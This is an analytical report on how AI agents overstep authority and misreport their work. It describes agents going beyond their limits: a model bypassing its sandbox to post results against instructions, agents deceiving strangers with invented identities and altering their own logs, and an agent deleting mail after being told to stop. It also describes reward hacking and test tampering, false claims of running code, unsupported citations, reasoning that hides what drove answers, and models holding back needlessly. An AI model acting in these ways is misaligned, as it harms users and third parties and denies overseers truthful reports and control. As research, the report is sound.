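OpenAI had seen the problem earlier in the year, in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which called for submitting results on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model found a way to submit after about an hour. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

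The model's two instructions conflicted, which makes its choice easier to understand but doesn't excuse it. Authority over where the results went belonged to the people who set the task, not to a web page with contest rules. The posting also couldn't be undone in practice. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it and benefited from a real improvement that OpenAI hadn't decided to publish.

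OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. After several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The incidents prove that such a model can overstep, but OpenAI gave no number of runs, before or after, so we can't tell how often this happens.

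Several other reports do give the total number of tests. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 122 cybersecurity tests in which models had internet access and lowered safeguards. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of them, or 8 percent, according to VTC News' *AI của Anthropic và OpenAI giả mạo danh tính*. Most of these cases involved Mythos 5, and the rest involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the agent invented identities to deceive people connected with a public software project, and altered its own log when challenged. AISI recorded no damage.

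Anthropic replied that the researchers had removed the model's protections and set no limits on its internet access. This is a good reason not to expect 8 percent in ordinary use, but it doesn't mean the actions were permitted, because a tester who leaves internet access open hasn't agreed to let the model deceive strangers.

Anthropic's own search gives a far lower figure. The company scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems, or about one in 47,000. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the company later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that its AI-assisted search had missed. The 141,000 also counts transcripts regardless of whether the model could reach an outside system, but the rate should be based only on runs in which it could. Mint reports that METR has collected 44 known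 incidents up to May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, but there is no total number of runs from which to calculate a rate.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement of how agents exceed their authority in everyday tasks. Its 286 test tasks, developed from 44 real cases, cover work such as email, travel, finance and programming. Each task specifies an instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions fall outside it. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that publishes the user's code in a forum reply has overstepped, even if it finds the right fix.

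The group ran four models on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate in any configuration, 10.5 percent, and GLM 5.3 had the highest, 26.6 percent. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1 percent against 19.3). In matched comparisons, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as misleading notes from earlier work (23.5 percent), than under malicious instructions planted in the material (17.6 percent). Developers have worked hard to make agents resist attacks, but an agent that resists them can still overstep when there is no attack.

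The study's tasks are based on cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each includes some pressure to do so again, so the 19.2 percent figure is better for comparing models than for predicting what will happen to an ordinary request. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) treats it as the failure rate a user should expect when delegating, which the study can't support.

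### What persistence is worth

The OpenAI model that posted its results against instructions had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI attributes both the model's usefulness and its unwanted actions to persistence. Earlier models tended to stop at an obstacle and return to the user, which is safe but leaves the user to do the work.

Questions also take up the user's time. Suppose an agent on a long job makes 60 small choices that its instructions don't cover, and each question takes the user three minutes, including the time to refocus on their own work. Answering them all would take three hours. Most users would soon approve every request without reading it, or do the job themselves.

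People also tolerate more initiative than a literal reading of their instructions would allow. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction and a proposed action. In 12 of them, the instruction asked for something narrower than the action, such as reviewing a calendar for conflicts when the action was to move a meeting. In eight of those 12, a majority of the students still said the agent should go ahead.

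Ten models judged the same scenarios. The table gives two kinds of disagreement with the students' majority for five of them.

| Model | Acted when students would not | Held back when students would act |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |

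Every model held back in about a fifth or more of the cases where the students wanted action, so needless caution is also a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely of these five models to act without asking, though it had the lowest rate of overstepping in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Both results can be right, because a model can stay within its assignment and still act too quickly. Zhang and colleagues counted actions outside the assignment, while many of Pochampally's scenarios concern an action that the user requested but might want to confirm because it is costly or permanent.

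The first argument against unlimited persistence is that it can affect people who never delegated anything to the agent, such as the owner of the access token at Anthropic and the owner of the test currency. A benefit to the user does not replace their consent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the user may also have to answer for what the agent does. And the model can misjudge harm in ways that the user, who knows the circumstances, would have noticed at once.

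Agents also overstep when they don't need to. Zhang and colleagues built every task so that an agent could complete it within its authority, but agents overstepped anyway, sometimes while failing the task as well. When the only route is forbidden, an agent that refuses it leaves the user without a result, but the user accepted that outcome by forbidding the route.

### When to ask first

Under a simple rule, the agent should ask the user before acting when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the user would object to the action, *L* is the harm if they do, and *c* is the burden of asking.

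In one of Pochampally's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent comes to a small image. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the user wants to keep it, and asking takes a minute. If the agent moves the image to the trash and the user would need a minute to restore it, the expected loss is three seconds, and the agent should go ahead. If, under the same instruction, the agent would delete the image permanently and the user would need an hour to make another, the expected loss is three minutes, and the agent should ask.

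The rule fails on the stolen test currency. The coins were worthless, so *L* was close to zero and asking would never have been worthwhile. The model reasoned in roughly this way. A sensible rule therefore needs some limits that apply before any weighing. If the user or developer has forbidden a means, the agent shouldn't use it unless that person lifts the ban. If the access or property belongs to someone else, the agent should report that it is stuck, because the user can't grant permission to use, say, a colleague's credentials.

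An agent should weigh whether to use a method that nobody has mentioned. It can go ahead if the method uses few resources and is easy to undo, such as drawing the frames of a film, provided it tells the user afterwards. It should ask before doing anything that uses a lot of resources, is permanent or is visible to other people. People will continue to disagree about where the boundary lies. All three of Pochampally's students agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so no fixed setting will suit everybody.

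Current models follow parts of this rule. In Pochampally's study, every model's willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the instruction no longer covered the proposed action. Making an action irreversible reduced willingness by 17 to 63 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models, which is worrying because the contest entry, the Slack message and the forum reply were all public or semi-public posts. However, the study tested each feature in only three families of scenarios, so the comparison may not hold for other situations.

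Judging correctly is also easier than acting correctly. Pochampally gave the models simulated tools and some of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out. Every model stopped to ask less often than when it only judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. A developer who tests an agent by asking what it would do may greatly overestimate how well it will behave.

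In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped 14.0 percent of the time when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6 percent when they didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so the difference may come partly from the tasks or the models. Some agents that asked still overstepped, even though the simulated user refused every improper proposal. An agent can ask about one thing and overstep in another. It helps to ask for permission and for missing facts separately. In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" settled 97.5 percent of simple requests for permission but was much less reliable when the agent's question also asked for missing facts.

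Written rules do not always keep models within their permissions. Pochampally tested three models on cases where an explicit policy determined the answer, and their accuracy was between 97.3 and 100 percent. But Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's long-running model both acted against explicit instructions. The difference is most likely that Pochampally's cases were short, with the rule in plain view, whereas Opus 4.6 faced tasks it could not complete as instructed. OpenAI's model worked for much longer, and the company found that its models' recall of instructions was worse on long runs.

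In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost part of her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked properly for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. SmarterArticles reports that the rule apparently dropped out when the software condensed the mail to fit the model's context. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. If the software itself had blocked deletions until she approved them, losing the rule from the model's context would not have mattered.

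## Passing the test without doing the task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that adds up invoices incorrectly. A test checks that the total for one sample invoice is $418.50. The agent could correct the arithmetic, or it could add a line that returns 418.50 whenever the program is given that invoice. The test passes either way, but only the corrected program will total other invoices correctly.

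The added line is an example of reward hacking, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. The reward measures only part of what the developer wants, so training can reinforce a hack as easily as a real solution. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a model receives no reward during METR's tests. The tests instead reveal a habit the model probably learned in training, but METR follows common usage and calls this reward hacking too.

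### Clever solutions and hacks

An unexpected solution can be legitimate. If a user wants a faster program and the agent finds an algorithm nobody had considered, the user has what they asked for. One way to tell such a solution from a hack is to imagine using the result where nothing is scoring it. METR once asked o3 for fast code to compute running totals on a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's code found that answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timing relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. According to comments in the code, it does the real computation when the scorer is absent, so a user would get correct totals but none of the speed.

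o3 had not misunderstood the task. METR asked it ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably maintained that its hacks were what the user wanted.

Studies differ on what they count as cheating, which makes their rates hard to compare. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) allows an agent to read the tests but counts any edit to them as reward hacking, even if the agent's answer is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes one run as tampering because the agent added its own test file after acknowledging a rule against modifying tests. METR counted runs in which an agent tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. In ordinary programming, editing a test can also be legitimate, because tests have to change when the program's intended behavior changes.

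### What a pass is worth

Reward hacking makes a passed test weaker evidence that the agent did the task, most of all on hard tasks. In this invented example, an agent attempts each kind of task 100 times, and an attempt passes only if it is a real solution or a hack.

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real solutions | 60 | 5 |
| Successful hacks | 10 | 10 |
| Total passes | 70 | 15 |
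| Share of passes that are hacks | 14% | 67% |

The agent hacks equally often on easier and harder tasks, but it solves fewer of the harder ones. A user can therefore be fairly confident in a pass on an easier task, while a pass on a harder task is more likely to be a hack than a solution. Users are also most likely to rely on the test for harder tasks, because they can't judge the work directly.

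### o3 in April 2025

METR found this problem when it tested o3 before the model's release. In passages that thezvi reproduced, METR estimated that o3 cheated in 1 to 2 percent of all attempts. It identified 7 cheating attempts out of 164 on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, and 8 out of more than 1,000 on HCAST, a broader suite of software tasks. METR scored these attempts as failures. If it had counted the 7 on RE-Bench as successes, o3's total on that suite would have been "well beyond expert performance".

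A few attempts could have had such a large effect because some RE-Bench scores have no upper limit, and the analysis often uses only the best score from a group of attempts. Suppose a suite has seven tasks, an expert scores 1 on each, and an agent makes eight attempts at each. Without cheating, the agent's best score on every task is 0.6, so its average is also 0.6. If it falsifies the clock in one of its 56 attempts and scores 40, its average rises to 6.2, about six times the expert's. Anyone who runs an agent several times and keeps the highest-scoring result takes the same risk.

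HCAST scores cannot exceed 1. Counting the 8 hacks on HCAST as successes would have added only about five minutes to o3's time horizon of an hour and a half.

The number of hacks METR found also depended on how it looked for them. Its June 2025 post put the rate at 0.7 percent of HCAST runs and about 30 percent of RE-Bench runs. Seven out of 164 is only 4 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from a more thorough search. METR first looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run on three groups of tasks and found many hacks that had failed. On runs from an older Claude model, it compared the search for high scores with having a language model read the transcripts. Together the two methods found five hacks, but only two turned up in both searches. METR warned that its counts might be significant underestimates.

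### GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026

A year later, METR (2026) could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of reward hacking. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

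The time horizon refers to human working time and not, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, to how long the model can run. METR gives a model more than 100 tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating:

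| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. An invented case helps explain how the same runs can lead to such different results. Suppose a model solves nearly all the short tasks, but of the ten longest it solves three, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate on the long tasks is 30 percent, so the horizon is shorter than those tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent. The success rate then never falls to half within the suite, so the horizon has to be extrapolated beyond METR's longest tasks. If the cheating attempts are discarded, the rate is 60 percent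 but rests on only five tasks, so the horizon is very uncertain.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a hack as a failure assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding hacks would be fair if they occurred at random, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum, since any hacks METR missed still count as successes. METR also believes the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

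Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

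### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Closing the loophole and rerunning the task avoids the choice between these assumptions. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. After long, unsuccessful searches, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes looked for the benchmark's answers instead. In a corrected system card, Anthropic reports 11 unintended solutions in a multi-agent run, or about 0.9 percent of the questions. Some may have been accidental, because an agent can also come across a leaked answer during an ordinary search.

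Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. Opus 4.6 still got eight of them right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. In a separate single-agent run, Anthropic found three unintended solutions that its earlier checks had missed. It marked these wrong without a second attempt, which lowered that score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent.

The eight correct answers are good evidence that a model may take a shortcut on a question it could have answered properly, so counting every hack as a failure can underrate a model. The size of this effect varies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 unintended solutions in its multi-agent run but got only five of those questions right on the rerun, according to Anthropic. Rerunning is relatively easy when the fix is to block some web pages. METR would have had to repair each faulty task, and GPT-5.6 Sol might then have found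 other loopholes.

In the most serious case so far, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying to understand the test's scorer more than to get its answer keys.

### Does it happen in ordinary work?

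All these cases come from tests with automatic scorers, which most users never give an agent, so this behavior may be less common in ordinary use. METR's results partly support this. o3 hacked far more often on RE-Bench, where it could read the whole scoring function, than on HCAST, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR also thinks its tests are probably more like the environments where models learn to get high scores than those where they learn to follow users' instructions.

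Evidence is mixed on whether a clearer prompt reduces hacking. METR tried different prompts, including instructions not to cheat, on one of the tasks o3 hacked most. With each prompt, o3 still planned a hack in most of its 20 runs, including 14 of 20 when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. In a one-week student-style project published by BlueDot Impact, o3 hacked a similar task in all ten runs, but in only three of ten after the author added a line threatening disqualification for cheating. The author calls the effect brittle, and with so few runs the size of the drop is uncertain.

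Ordinary programming does have scorers, however, because programmers use tests to decide whether code works. A benchmark can hide its tests, but in a typical project they sit alongside the code the agent is editing. *The Verification Horizon* lists ways agents tamper with tests in tasks based on software projects, such as weakening a check, changing the expected output or marking a test to be skipped. *Your AIs Don't Do What You Want* mentions similar complaints from users about agents that comment out a failing test so that it no longer runs. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* noted in April 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also showed many signs of reward hacking, especially with code. These reports establish that such behavior happens outside the laboratory, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

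The best evidence that a habit can carry over from training into everyday use comes from GPT-5.1. Jayjader, a commenter on a web forum, quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. It kept doing this after release, even though users weren't scoring it. The habit accounted for most of the deceptive behavior that OpenAI found in the deployed model, though the total amount of deception may have been small.

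The habit also appeared in an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-5.1 that used only requests from GPT-5 traffic, and the company says such evaluations can reveal new faults before a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this kind of simulation gave informative estimates of misbehavior for four GPT-5 series releases, though only the GPT-5.4 estimates were true predictions and the rest were retrospective. Realistic tool results remain difficult to simulate, which seriously limits the method for behavior that involves tools. For OpenAI's own coding agents, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that circumventing restrictions, deception and concealed uncertainty each affected less than 1 percent of traffic, though none of these is the same as reward hacking.

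The objection is therefore right that METR's reward hacking rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary requests, and the rate in everyday work may be much lower. But even if the overall rate is low, a user is still at risk when the task is hard and the only evidence that it was done is a test the agent can edit.

A fall in the rate of detected cheating wouldn't necessarily mean that models cheat less. Interconnects was confident in 2025 that more complex training could reduce the problem. METR cautions that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and cites OpenAI research in which this happened. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fixing them, so that exploiting them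 no longer earns a reward.

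## Whether the model's account of its work is true

GPT-5.1 could pretend to search because its users had little besides its own word for what it had done. A user who delegates a task may see up to four accounts of the work:

- The *action log* lists the tool calls and their results. The software around the model keeps it.
- The *report* is what the model tells the user it did, such as "I ran the script and checked the total."
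- The *sources* are the pages the model cites for its claims.
- The *written reasoning* is the text the model produces before its answer. Many products show only a summary of it.

Only the log is a record of what the model did, because the software adds an entry when the model calls a tool. The model writes its report and its reasoning, and either can describe events that didn't happen. A cited page usually exists independently of the model, but the model chose the page and wrote the claim attached to it.

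A log can show that a search ran, but not that the model understood the results. It is also unreliable if the agent can change it. In the worst of the incidents AISI reported, the agent altered its own log.

### Reports of actions

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, studied more than 1,000 conversations with a pre-release version of o3 in April 2025. The model had no tools in these tests, so it couldn't run code, but in 71 transcripts it claimed to have done so on a laptop of its own. Transluce also counted 352 invented justifications for code the model had supposedly run. Slashdot's *OpenAI Puzzled as New Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates* repeats one of o3's claims, that it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT".

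In one conversation, o3 presented a number as a prime that it had found with code. The number was divisible by 3, so it was not prime. Anyone can check this by seeing whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3. Programs that look for primes usually try small divisors first and would reject such a number at once, so the wrong answer was good evidence that no such program had produced it.

This check catches only some false reports, so passing it doesn't confirm that the model ran any code. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a third of all numbers with those endings are divisible by 3. If a model makes up a number with a plausible ending, the digit test will therefore catch it one time in three. Transluce knew that no code had run in any of its cases only because the model had no way to run any.

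The missing tools also limit how far the study's findings apply to ChatGPT, where o3 could use Python and had less occasion to pretend that it had. Transluce's conversations were also tests rather than a sample of ordinary use. Still, a model should say when it lacks a tool, and o3 often didn't.

Newer models describe their work much more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test in which a task would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a second test, on coding tasks, Sol falsely reported completed actions, tool access, checks or work still in progress four times as often as Astra.

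Both comparisons are ratios, so they don't give the underlying rates. A tenfold improvement could mean a fall from 50 percent to 5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Even the underlying rates wouldn't apply to everyday use, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and left out the standing instructions it normally uses to discourage them.

The card also gives counts from tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo doubts that the low rates are substantial evidence about the model's alignment,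 because Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding work. Its monitor found minor misbehavior, such as overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, in 13.6 percent of Astra's runs, down from 19.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also flagged deception and concealed uncertainty less often. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the monitor judged misbehavior from the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning discloses less than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The search and coding tests avoid this problem by comparing the final message with the facts, so they are better evidence that reports have become more honest.

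### Dead links, wrong pages and partial support

A citation should let the user check a claim without trusting the model, but it can fail in three ways. Suppose a report claims that California's electricity demand rose 6 percent last summer because of air conditioning. The link may be dead, it may open a page about Texas, or it may open a page that confirms the 6 percent but doesn't mention the cause. The user can spot a dead link by clicking it and a page about the wrong state by glancing at it, but has to read the page and compare it with the claim to notice that the cause is missing.

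Dead links were an early complaint about o3. Kian Katanforoosh, who teaches at Stanford, told reporters that it often gave his team broken links. A dead link may point to a page that has since disappeared or to one that never existed. To distinguish the two, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy from any date.

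| System | Dead links | Probably invented | Page disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Deep research systems run many searches and write a long report with citations. OpenAI's system cited more dead links than GPT-4.1 but fewer invented ones, so most of its dead links probably once worked. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, which seems too confident because a real page that was never archived would also count as invented.

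In a larger set of 168,021 links from three newer models, 8.2 percent were dead. The rate varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in medicine.

Software can fix most dead links. When researchers gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing its own links, the share of dead ones fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. But the tool only checks that a page exists, and a working link to the wrong page may mislead a user more than a dead one.

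*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested for all three failures. The researchers had 14 models write cited reports on questions from a set of 130, retrieved every cited page, and used a language model to judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
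| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

A user therefore learns very little from a quick look at a citation. A page cited by GPT-5.4 has a 48 percent chance of supporting the claim. If the user opens the link and finds that it works and the page is on topic, the chance rises only to 51 percent (47.7 divided by 93.7). For Claude Opus 4.5, it rises from 77 to 80 percent. Both calculations assume that every page that supports a claim is also on topic.

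Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. A true statement with a poorly chosen link fails this test, and a false statement copied accurately from a bad website passes, so the share of unsupported claims isn't the share of false ones. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, judges separately whether the cited page supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does. It also has a partial-support category for pages that back only one component of a claim.

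A reader who confirms that a cited paper exists still knows little about whether it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers that three models gave in answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The judging model found that 47 percent of the papers supported only part of the claim, 37 percent supported all of it, and 16 percent were the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 11 percent. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so some papers rated as partial support may fully support the claim in their main text.

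More searching may make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured the share of claims with support:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The decline is large, but part of it may come from how the group matched claims with links. Its software applied a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it. If a model wrote four sentences and meant the link to support only the last, the software could count the other three as failures. Models that search more may write longer passages of this kind. The results for two calls, 78.6 and 80.0 percent, may also rest on very few citations, since they match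 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5.

Checking only an answer's citations misses claims that have none. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. The first grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the second marks which sources actually support it. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. One of its six relevant statements has no support in any listed source, so its share of unsupported statements is 1/6.

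They ran 303 questions through nine public systems in August 2025:

| System | Accurate citations | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

YouChat's citations were nearly as accurate as those of GPT-5 deep research, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in its sources. A user who checked only a few citations would have greatly overestimated how well its answers were supported. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the judging model's verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement). It is also hard to see how more than half of Perplexity's citations could be accurate when almost none of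 its statements were supported. The models, questions and judges differ from those of Onweller and colleagues, so comparing the two studies can't show whether citations improved between 2025 and 2026.

In systems with several agents, an error can occur before any agent starts writing the report. One agent may read the web pages and write a short note, which another agent uses to write the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has people compare the report with these notes without opening the web pages. If a sentence in the report departs from the note, the writing agent made the mistake, but if it matches the note but not the web page, the mistake came earlier.

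### What the reasoning leaves out

Researchers use planted hints to test whether the reasoning a user can read shows why the model gave its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions that influence.

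In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models often didn't mention hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint more often when it was a professor's opinion (53.9 percent) than when it was a supposed earlier answer (35.5 percent).

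These rates depend on who or what judges whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A ten-point gap between two models in different studies may therefore be due only to how the studies classified their cases.

The final answer usually discloses less than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used almost the same cases to look for words related to the hint in each:

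| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answer omitted the hint in about two thirds of cases, and in more than four fifths of those, the reasoning mentioned it. GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times without mentioning it in any of its answers. Access to the reasoning therefore helps, though probably less than the table suggests. The search terms included ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in long reasoning for other reasons. The reasoning may also mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

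Asking the model to explain its work afterwards may not help. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers insert a reason into the model's reasoning, for example that it should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. Because they know the inserted reason, they can compare it with the explanation the model gives. According to the paper's title, the inserted reasons affect the answers, but the models don't disclose them.

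Many products show a summary of the model's reasoning, and summarizing can lose further information. Young's studies used the full reasoning, so their rates can't be applied to summaries.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the monitorability of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can work out from a model's reasoning what the model did or what influenced it. In one kind of test, OpenAI adds a hint and asks the monitor whether the hint affected the answer. In another, the task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In a third, the monitor has to judge whether the model's output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task.

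When given only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly so, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of similar length.

In other tests it didn't. On health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers in this test referred to the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, the reverse of the usual pattern in Young's data. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code modularization (splitting a program into parts), while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more plainly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this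 wording is necessarily deliberate concealment.

Nobody told Astra to hide anything in the tests just described. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that is true of its more alarming results.

Astra can also write reasoning that has no visible connection to its answer. In one example from the system card, Astra had instructions to think about anything except the question, which asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time when that reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The rates for two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, were 16.1 percent and 1.7 percent.

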